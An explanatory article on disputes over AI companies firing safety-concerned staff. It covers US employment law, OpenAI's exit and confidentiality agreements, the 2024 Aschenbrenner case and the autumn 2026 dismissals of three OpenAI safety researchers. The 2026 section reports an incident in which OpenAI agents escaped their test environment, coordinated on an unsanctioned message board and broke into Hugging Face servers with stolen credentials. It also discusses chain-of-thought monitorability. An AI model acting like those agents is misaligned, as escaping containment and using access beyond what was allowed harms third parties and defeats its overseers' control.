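# Dismissals of safety-concerned staff at AI companies and the disputes over why they were fired

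## How a company dismisses someone and how the reasons reach the public

Since 2020 several AI companies have fired employees who had raised concerns about the safety or security of the company's work. The company typically says that the employee broke a rule, often one about confidential information, while the employee says that the rule was an excuse and that they were fired for raising the concern. Outsiders must judge between the two accounts, usually without the documents that would settle the matter. The cases run from Google in 2020 to OpenAI in October 2026, and understanding them requires some knowledge of employment law and of what AI researchers sign when they join and leave.

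### At-will employment

In most countries an employer needs a cause to dismiss someone, such as poor performance, misconduct or economic necessity. In the United States, however, the default is at-will employment, according to NCSL, the association of US state legislatures. The employer may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason, and the employee may leave just as freely. Every state except Montana presumes that employment is at will. In California, where OpenAI and xAI have their offices, the California Labor Code, *Section 2922* (2024), applies this rule to jobs without a fixed term.

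The relevant legal exception is for retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern. Federal and state statutes forbid it, but each statute covers only certain kinds of reports.

A company could therefore lawfully fire a researcher without giving an explanation, but it has good reason to give one. The California Chamber of Commerce warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone does not protect them against most wrongful termination suits or retaliation charges. If the employer gives no reason, the employee's explanation is the only one available. The stated ground, meaning the reason the employer gives to the employee or in public, is therefore partly a legal precaution. It may still be true, since a company with an honest reason has the same motive to write it down as a company with something to hide.

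### What an AI researcher signs

On joining, an AI researcher signs a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders seldom see the text, but companies quote it when they sue. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a researcher who had resigned, and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces terms from the form that every employee must sign. (The allegations against the researcher are one side's case, and nobody in that dispute had raised a safety concern.)

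The form defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI, including anything non-public that a competitor could use against it. Employees must keep this information secret even after they leave, unless their work requires disclosure or a company officer expressly permits it. A departing employee must return every document, hand over a copy of anything confidential on a personal device, delete the original, and give xAI access to the device to check. The employee also agrees that any actual or threatened breach does xAI irreparable injury, which helps the company if it seeks a court order.

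OpenAI's staff sign an agreement with almost the same title. In a leaked exit contract, OpenAI (2024) defined its "proprietary information" to include forecasts, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies", as well as trade secrets and computer programs. Read literally, that covers most of what a safety researcher would have to mention to make a specific complaint to anyone outside the company, such as how few people work on security, when the company expects a dangerous capability, or which test it skipped.

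Passing confidential information to someone not authorised to have it is a leak, whether in a chat with a researcher at another institution or a call to a journalist. Terms this broad probably cover a good deal of ordinary professional conversation, so a company that looks for a breach by a particular employee has a fair chance of finding one. The same clause also protects the company's real secrets.

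### The investigation

OpenAI has published a policy describing how it investigates its staff. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable at the time.

In the policy, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives examples of misconduct that include media leaks and other unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper access to systems, and moving internal information out of the company. After a check for conflicts of interest, a report of misconduct goes to an investigating team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers attached to Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether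 anyone broke the law or a policy. The findings go to human resources and others who need to know, and then to "the appropriate manager", who agrees the outcome and any discipline with the investigator. The person who made the report hears the result as far as privacy and legal obligations allow.

The documents include electronic records, and a case often begins with them. In the xAI suit, the company said that a routine review of security software logs on 11 August 2025 had revealed the copying, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. In-person meetings followed on 14 and 15 August, by which time the researcher had hired a criminal defence lawyer. xAI got access to the researcher's devices on 18 August.

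In such an interview, the employee may be questioned by a lawyer whose client is the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, on this point, and adds that OpenAI does not promise to refrain from invoking attorney-client privilege over what people said during an investigation. This privilege keeps a client's talks with its lawyers out of court, so even a judge may not see the best evidence of why a company acted.

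AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, so an employee who has criticised management may depend on management for the final decision. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is reasonable, since otherwise nobody who had complained could receive a bad review, but it means that a dispute over retaliation depends on whether the feedback or performance management was honest.

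### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees receive the last document when they leave. OpenAI's had unusually severe terms, which Vox reporter Kelsey Piper obtained and published in May 2024.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that an employee earns, or vests, over time. The paperwork that people signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days or lose the units, including those already vested. A release of claims ordinarily means a promise not to sue. The document that arrived at the exit did contain such a promise, and it expressly covered wrongful termination, whistleblowing, retaliation and defamation. But OpenAI had added more:

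- The signer would make no disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This is a non-disparagement clause, and it differs from a confidentiality clause because it reaches criticism that draws only on public information.
- The signer would keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family.
- Disputes would go to private arbitration, with no judge or jury.
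- If the signer broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity and claim damages.

Signers remained free to give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money that an agency's case might win for them.

The leaked copy was written for an employee who resigned. Employees OpenAI dismissed could be worse off, because a separate clause in the equity paperwork cancelled the units of anyone fired for "cause".

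Almost everyone seems to have signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused, even though he expected to lose his vested equity. He later said so in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised after the Vox report and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Days later, Vox obtained further documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the equity terms, Gizmodo reported. The signatures show that the executives approved the documents, but not whether they had read the clause.

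OpenAI backed down within about a week. On 23 May it told former employees that it had never cancelled vested units and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It promised to remove the non-disparagement language from future exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company was sorry for the distress.

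OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms less consistently than its announcement suggested. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that invited former staff to say whether they were free to speak, estimated that over 500 people might have signed such terms. Five of them had publicly reported being released by then. Some who replied had received an email releasing them from just the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. Others had received one in which OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One person who had been released from the non-disparagement clause noticed that they were still barred from mentioning the agreement, and wrote to human resources for permission to disclose the release.

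That August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements. Whistleblowers had already complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and Grassley (2024) was concerned that the terms might be stifling protected disclosures, which are reports that employers cannot legally punish. In October, OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in which it promised not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern later proves unsubstantiated. That promise may be of little use to an employee in court. Written policies can sometimes create an implied contract, as NCSL explains, but a clear disclaimer prevents this, and AIWI describes at-will disclaimers as standard across US technology companies.

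When it published the 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) repeated that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee, by then working with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, named these agreements as one of the biggest forces against safety-related criticism of AI companies. The others were the companies' informal power over people and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. The commenter reasoned that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what someone observed inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

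### Why both accounts are partial

A company that has just fired someone has good reasons to say little. Details of a personnel investigation are private, a public accusation can lead to a defamation suit, and any explanation can be used as evidence if the employee sues. A company with a bad case can use these reasons to avoid explaining the dismissal just as easily as one with a good case. The company usually gives only a sentence or two that names a policy breach without describing what the employee did.

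Former employees may stay quiet because they have signed an agreement limiting what they can say, hope to keep their equity, or want another job in a small industry. Those who do speak choose what to disclose. They know what they did and what the company told them when it fired them, but they have not seen the messages in which managers discussed the dismissal. The company has those messages and the logs of what the employee did, but publishes neither unless a court orders it to.

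Reporters rely on anonymous sources to fill gaps in the public account. Bloomberg's story on the exit agreements, for instance, relied on one "person familiar with the matter" to describe the mood among staff. Staff have good reason to stay anonymous. Of the 13 current and former employees who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies for a right to warn the public, six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. But a reader cannot tell whether an unnamed source is a friend of the employee, a member of the security team or someone repeating office talk, and two newspapers may have spoken to the same person. OpenAI stopped defending its exit agreements within days of Vox obtaining the contract, but disputed firings rarely produce a document like that.

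### Pretext, mixed motive and three separate questions

Suppose an engineer at an AI company complains to her director in March that his team cut a model's safety tests short. In April, security staff discover that she copied test results to her own laptop, which the rules forbid, and the company fires her for it.

If the director had wanted her gone since March and asked security to find something, the laptop is a pretext, a stated ground that hides the real reason. She did copy the files, but a pretext can be accurate about the employee and misleading only about the motive. Alternatively, security may have found the files by chance and would have wanted her disciplined anyway, and the director, still annoyed, turned a warning into a dismissal. That would be a mixed motive, in which a legitimate cause and a retaliatory one both contribute. Courts have tests for how much the retaliatory part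 must contribute. For anyone else, the most useful evidence would be a comparator, another engineer who copied files but had never complained. If he kept his job, the laptop alone does not explain her dismissal.

The story contains three questions, and different evidence answers each of them.

- Was the concern sound? The test records would show whether the team cut the tests short, and an expert could say whether it mattered.
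- Was the stated ground true? The laptop and the rulebook would show whether she copied the files and whether that was a breach.
- Did the concern help cause the firing? Here one needs the managers' messages, the timing and the comparator, to judge whether she would have kept her job had she said nothing in March.

Whether she copied the files, whether she was fired because of her complaint, and whether she was right about the tests are independent questions. She may have copied the files and been fired for that alone, with the complaint in March a coincidence. She may have copied them and been fired because of the complaint. Managers who bore her no grudge may have fired her by mistake because of a mix-up with a colleague in the logs. Or the director may have invented the accusation to get rid of her. Each of these could have happened whether or not she was right about the tests, because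 a director can resent a mistaken complaint as much as a correct one, and being right about the tests wouldn't entitle her to take the results home. There are therefore eight possible combinations.

People who argue publicly about these firings tend to conflate separate questions. Supporters of the employee cite the seriousness of the concern as if it proved retaliation, while defenders of the company cite the breach as if it ruled retaliation out.

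## OpenAI, April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says OpenAI would have given him just a warning if he had not already got into trouble for complaining to the board about the company's security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Izmailov appears never to have discussed his own dismissal in public.

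Nearly all the detail comes from an interview with Aschenbrenner that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner had something to gain from it, since he was launching an investment firm and a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, about how soon AI would transform the world and what America stood to lose if it fell behind. His story that OpenAI fired him after he warned it about Chinese spies could help promote both. But he also says he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he did not want to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

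### From the memo to the firing

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and was on its superalignment team from the start. OpenAI announced the team that July, with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. The team's task was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than the people supervising them.

That year Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was what he calls a major security incident, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

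Aschenbrenner says it was clear within days that the leadership was very unhappy with him. The board had apparently been hassling them about security. He says human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic.

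Aschenbrenner gives no month for the memo, the incident or the warning. He says he wrote the planning document a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, which would put it in about September 2023.

In November the board, with Sutskever's support, fired Altman. About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman was back within five days. Aschenbrenner did not sign, though he says he was pressured to. He agreed that the board had lost too much trust to continue, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it.

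In April 2024, Aschenbrenner was taken aside to talk with a lawyer, and the conversation "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do anything a human brain can do. The lawyer also asked how secure AGI should be, whether the government should be involved, what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues, came back and told him he was fired. The company had gone through all his digital files from his time there, and he says that is when it found the leak.

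The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 11 April. It cited one source, "a person with knowledge of the situation", and wrote that it was not clear what the two men had leaked. Silicon UK, citing the same report, said the firings followed an internal investigation. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Hemmadi (2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*).

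Other outlets repeated the story in more definite terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* called Izmailov a safety researcher, although The Information had said that he worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Gizmodo later wrote that both men had leaked information "to journalists". Aschenbrenner's account doesn't mention a journalist, and OpenAI has never publicly said that one was involved. Most people would judge leaking to a reporter more harshly than sharing a document with outside researchers, so the error did Aschenbrenner some damage.

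### The 2023 breach

In July 2024 The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to two people familiar with the incident, the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models.

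Executives told the staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. But some employees worried that China could carry out a similar hack.

The article supports Aschenbrenner on several points. It states as fact that he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries, particularly China, from stealing its secrets. It also shows that colleagues shared his worry and that an intruder had breached OpenAI's security.

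It does not confirm that this was the incident that made him go to the board, and the dates suggest that it wasn't. According to the Times, the memo came after the breach, which he had alluded to on a podcast. By his own account, he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident. He also told Patel that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 just before his "cliff", the date on which a new employee's first equity vests. A cliff usually comes after one year. If his did, he started in about the spring of 2023, too late to have written a memo a few weeks before a break-in early that year. A footnote at this point in Patel's transcript corrects an earlier link to an item that "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to".

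There may have been a second incident that nobody has identified, or Aschenbrenner may have confused when the break-in happened with when he learned of it. The Times article contains no independent evidence about the HR warning or the reasons for the firing; for both, the paper relied on what he and OpenAI said.

### The planning document

The document that OpenAI called a leak set out ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner says he spent a day on it. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account with three external researchers for feedback. Before sending it, he checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future large computer cluster for training models. He left in a link to some internal slides, which the researchers could not open.

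OpenAI told its employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. When he and others pressed the company to say what was confidential in the document at issue, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 to 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. Neither side has published the document, so this description comes only from Aschenbrenner.

His answer is that the dates were no secret. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it gave itself four years to solve the problem, which means 2027. Altman talked that way in public all the time, he says, and Leike had mentioned the planning horizon on a podcast. (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* attributes the four-year goal to an OpenAI "Preparedness document" instead. This is probably a slip, since OpenAI only launched its preparedness work in October 2023, after he says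 he wrote his document.)

The announcement helps him, but it does not cover the whole line. It gave a research team's four-year deadline for solving a problem, whereas a plan for AGI in 2027 or 2028 is a forecast about the company's main product, and competitors would like to know how seriously the company takes it. The second half of the line is more awkward, because it seems to mean that OpenAI was planning for AGI without deadlines for being ready for it, which no company would announce about itself. OpenAI's exit contract listed forecasts and policies as proprietary information, and a strict lawyer could find a little of each in the line. It is much harder to see what harm could have come from three safety researchers reading it.

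Whether OpenAI normally enforced its rules this strictly matters more than the wording. Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" and happened constantly. If so, many other employees did what he did, but none has come forward by name. Mowshowitz wrote that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed the norm, but in the interview Aschenbrenner told Patel only that he had spoken to a few dozen former colleagues and that they all said "that's insane". They were responding to his version of events, and he is the source for their response.

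Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, described the norms differently that same month when he criticised the open letter on the right to warn. In comments Mowshowitz reprinted, he wrote that staff at the leading labs had always been free to voice worries about AI, with their leaders' support, and that there was "just one red line", sharing confidential information. He was not writing about Aschenbrenner, but if he was right about the rule, it is easy to see how a manager could fire someone over a document that its author considered harmless.

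### Candour and talk about policy

OpenAI also complained that Aschenbrenner had been "unforthcoming" during the investigation. He said at first that he could not remember whom he had sent the document to, only that he had discussed its ideas with some external researchers. He points out that the document was more than six months old and that he had shared it from his work account, where the company could look up the recipients. That is a fair point, and he may simply have forgotten, but someone being evasive could have given the same answer. Only notes or a recording of the conversation would show which it was, and if any exist, OpenAI is the most likely to have them.

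The other complaint was that he was "engaging on policy in a way they didn't like". He had told a couple of external researchers, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. OpenAI also cited a direct message he had written to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. He says he was discussing this view with lots of people in the field and thought doing so was well within the company's norms. This complaint has no obvious connection with confidential information. If his account is accurate, OpenAI objected to his opinions, or at least to his airing them, as well as to the document.

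Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI went on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire Aschenbrenner. He argues that if this thin document was the worst thing a full search could find, Aschenbrenner must have been more careful than the typical employee of an AI lab. The argument would be strong if it were certain that OpenAI targeted him before looking for an offence, but the interview doesn't establish this. Aschenbrenner never says what set off the investigation, or whether OpenAI searched his files before or after the lawyer questioned him. OpenAI fired two people for leaking at about the same time, so it could have been investigating another leak when it found his document. In that case searching his files would have been routine, though this wouldn't explain the questions about his loyalty.

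### "A firing and not a warning"

Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI made it very explicit when it dismissed him that the security memo was a major reason. He quotes the company as saying the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." If someone at OpenAI said that, the company connected his complaint with his dismissal.

He put it in more than one way, though. When Patel asked whether the problem was that he had shared the memo with the board, he said it was the warning he had received for the memo. A few minutes later he said he would not have been fired "if not for the security memo", but when Patel misunderstood him, he went back to the warning.

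The difference matters because employers routinely punish a second offence more severely than a first. An HR manager with no feelings about the memo could see one warning on file and decide that another breach meant dismissal, and she might well tell the employee so. That procedure is reasonable, provided that the first warning was for real misconduct.

According to Aschenbrenner, his first offence was telling OpenAI's board about a security weakness. Patel suggests in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command, but finds it odd to treat the board as an outside party when its job was to make sure the company kept to its mission. Companies do discipline people for going over their managers' heads. But if that was the whole of the first offence, he lost his job because of the complaint, even if the leak was real and everyone behaved calmly. Without it,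 he would have had a clean record in April and, by OpenAI's own reasoning, would have received a warning instead.

The warning may instead have concerned the content or tone of the memo, as the HR representative's remark about racism suggests. US federal law and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from working there because of their nationality, as the Times noted. An HR department might reasonably worry about a memo on Chinese espionage circulating in a company with Chinese employees, especially if its author was tactless. Mowshowitz calls the accusation of racism "totally absurd", which it may have been, but he had not seen the memo either. If OpenAI put the warning in writing, the text would show what it was for.

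No witness or document confirms that anyone said the sentence. Aschenbrenner was recalling the conversation about a month later and may have sharpened the wording. But the allegation is specific, OpenAI knows who was in the room, and the company has never denied this part of his story. It would also be natural to bring up an earlier warning when dismissing someone. OpenAI therefore probably mentioned the warning and probably said that it counted against him, though the exact words are less certain.

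### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on the interview, but a spokesperson told Business Insider that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally, including to the board, "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, the disagreement covered both OpenAI's security and the circumstances of his departure.

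The Times received almost the same answer when it asked OpenAI again in July 2024. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work".

These statements confirm that he raised security concerns and that those concerns reached the board. They do not mention the HR warning, the lawyer's questions or the planning document, so it is unclear whether "many of the claims" includes any of these.

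OpenAI's denial may be compatible with Aschenbrenner's account. The company could mean that the leak led to his separation and that the earlier warning only made the penalty heavier. The two sides would then agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the earlier warning "led to" his dismissal. In ordinary English it did, if he would otherwise have received only another warning. Or OpenAI could mean that the memo and the warning played no part, in which case one side is wrong about what happened. The company has never said which it means, but employers are usually vague about dismissals, so little can be inferred from its silence.

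### Pavel Izmailov

Nobody has reported what Izmailov allegedly leaked, who received it, or whether he admits it. There is no evidence that he had raised a concern about safety or security. Because he had spent time on the safety team and was named in the same news report as Aschenbrenner, commentators put him among the safety-minded staff whom OpenAI pushed out.

Aschenbrenner and Izmailov co-wrote the superalignment team's first paper, published in December 2023, which examined whether weaker supervisors can control stronger models. Sutskever was also a co-author, although The Information described only Aschenbrenner as his ally. On LinkedIn, Izmailov dated the end of his job at OpenAI to May 2024, a month after the report. The allegation apparently did not deter two of OpenAI's rivals from hiring him. He next listed a position at xAI and later one at Anthropic, where he worked on scalable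 oversight, much the same problem as in the 2023 paper.

Izmailov's case could help settle Aschenbrenner's. Suppose Izmailov also did no more than show a document to outside researchers, and never complained to anyone. OpenAI would then have fired someone with no warning on his record for the same offence, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that he was dismissed only because of his memo. If Izmailov instead passed something valuable to a competitor or a reporter, his dismissal would not show how OpenAI treated minor breaches. Aschenbrenner did not mention Izmailov when he explained his own firing to Patel.

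### Sutskever, Altman and the politics of the firing

The Information suggested another explanation. It called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. It also noted that the firings were among the first staff changes to surface since Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a board-led investigation exonerated him. On this theory, Aschenbrenner was fired because he belonged to the side that had opposed Altman. The Times reported that Aschenbrenner, too, considered his dismissal politically motivated.

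The lawyer's questions are the best evidence for it. The lawyer asked what Aschenbrenner did during the board crisis and whether his whole team was loyal, and neither question was needed to find out whether his Google Doc contained secrets. Aschenbrenner had also annoyed the leadership by pressing it to keep its public commitments and by asking whether partnering with "authoritarian dictatorships" to build the infrastructure for AGI was consistent with OpenAI's mission.

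One of those commitments was to give his own team, superalignment, 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reports that four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker the real figure was between one and two per cent. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Sutskever and Leike left within weeks of Aschenbrenner's firing, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

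The timing fits less well, because five months passed between the crisis and the dismissal, and OpenAI had promoted Aschenbrenner only "a few months before" it fired him. Sutskever supported the promotion, saying in effect that the company was lucky to have him. If the promotion came after November, whoever approved it was not holding it against Aschenbrenner that he had not signed the letter. Sutskever may also have been protecting him and later become unable to. OpenAI also did not fire everyone who had refused to sign. The two most senior people Aschenbrenner names, Leike and Andrej Karpathy, resigned.

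A simpler explanation is that he was hard to work with. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's readiness to be "astringent at meetings" and annoy his superiors was alarming. A former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Others admired the same trait. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, had proposed marking AI-generated text so that people could identify it. The proposal was languishing, and Aaronson recalled that Aschenbrenner immediately took responsibility for pushing it forward.

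Goldman also reports a more damaging claim by several researchers, that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the conversation. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny the claim through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the firing had nothing to do with it. If managers had heard the story, it might make OpenAI's suspicion of him more understandable, but nobody has said that they had.

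If OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for siding with Sutskever, the leak was a pretext, but his warning about Chinese espionage was not the reason either, contrary to what his supporters believe. His superiors may not have separated the warning from his loyalties, though. After the board had tried to remove the chief executive, they could easily have seen an employee who took complaints to directors as both a critic and an enemy. It would help to know whether he sent the memo before or after that November, but he has not said.

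### The documents that have not appeared

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seemed the most likely way for the company's internal records to become public. Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial in spring 2026, Sources reported, including parts of depositions from Altman, Murati, Sutskever and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley sat on the board until November 2023, so one of them may have received Aschenbrenner's memo if he sent it before then.

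Musk's case against OpenAI has revealed nothing about Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The lawyers focused on other matters. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, for example, covers Sutskever's time at OpenAI and the attempt to remove Altman. McCauley testified in May 2026 that she had increasingly doubted whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the company, according to Piedmont Exedra. A director with such doubts would presumably have welcomed a memo like Aschenbrenner's, but the testimony had no closer connection to his dismissal. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the trial ended that month with a verdict for OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

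Aschenbrenner does not appear to have sued, although Mowshowitz urged him to consult a lawyer. He has done well without a settlement; his fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. He declined to comment for Goldman's article, and his account of the firing is still essentially the one he gave Patel in 2024.

### The three questions

His concern was reasonable, though it is hard to say how right he was without the memo. In the 2023 break-in, an outsider obtained technical secrets but did not reach the systems that held the models. This supports his concern about secrets but is little evidence of how easily someone could have stolen the weights. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". The Times found little evidence in 2024 that AI was a significant national security risk, and Daniela Amodei, the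 president of Anthropic, said the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm. Both were assessing the models of the day, whereas Aschenbrenner was worried about later ones.

Aschenbrenner admits doing what OpenAI said it fired him for, but disputes calling it a leak. He sent an internal document to people outside the company, and a line in it may have been confidential under a strict reading of OpenAI's rules. Saying only that OpenAI fired him "for leaking" suggests something much worse. The charge against Izmailov can't be assessed because no details of it are known.

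The evidence that the concern helped cause the firing is mostly Aschenbrenner's own account, which is detailed and includes things that reflect poorly on him. OpenAI has disputed it only in general terms. The warning over the memo more likely than not counted against him in April 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered compared with the letter he did not sign, his friendship with Sutskever and his habit of irritating his superiors. He told Patel that OpenAI could reasonably have dismissed him by saying that it no longer trusted him "to toe the company line".

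## OpenAI, autumn 2026: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

Around 1 October 2026, two and a half years after dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI fired three more safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling confidential information. OpenAI says they violated clear policies, but the three say it used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

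In its public statements, OpenAI has treated the three as a group, but by their own accounts the company faulted Korbak for the way he communicated with METR, Balesni for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang for opening an executive's email. One of these accusations could be justified even if the others are not.

### The researchers and their work

Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on aligning language models with reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, and worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped run the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to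 train or use. These details come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page open letter that the three addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability with researchers from across the industry. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. Monitorability disappears if training produces misleading reasoning, or if developers switch to a design in which the model reasons internally instead of in words. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in the company's Astra models.

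Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents. OpenAI has let such evaluators examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered risks including deception, offensive hacking and laboratory biology.

This collaboration became much closer in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the environment where the company was testing them. With stolen login details, they then broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Outsiders need help from someone who knows the systems to make sense of such records, and Korbak was METR's technical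 point of contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation. In late August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that took up the idea, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included 394 people from OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

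### From September to OpenAI's second statement

On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's latest Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. On 10 September, Balesni wrote online that he worked at OpenAI and put the chance that AI could kill all humans above ten per cent. Korbak posted a day later that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang, responding to the departure of an Anthropic researcher, warned about speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Tech Times UK, which covered these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), found no reporting that linked them to the dismissals.

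On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. Ten days later the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI fired the three a little over a week later.

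The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, reported that the case involved alleged sharing of confidential information with an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not name the organisation. It told reporters that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", violating its policies and breaking trust. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

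The three said nothing in public for a week. OpenAI had evidently received their letter by Wednesday 7 October, because a research leader told staff in a memo that day that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three posted the letter on Thursday 8 October, and each added a personal account of what had happened.

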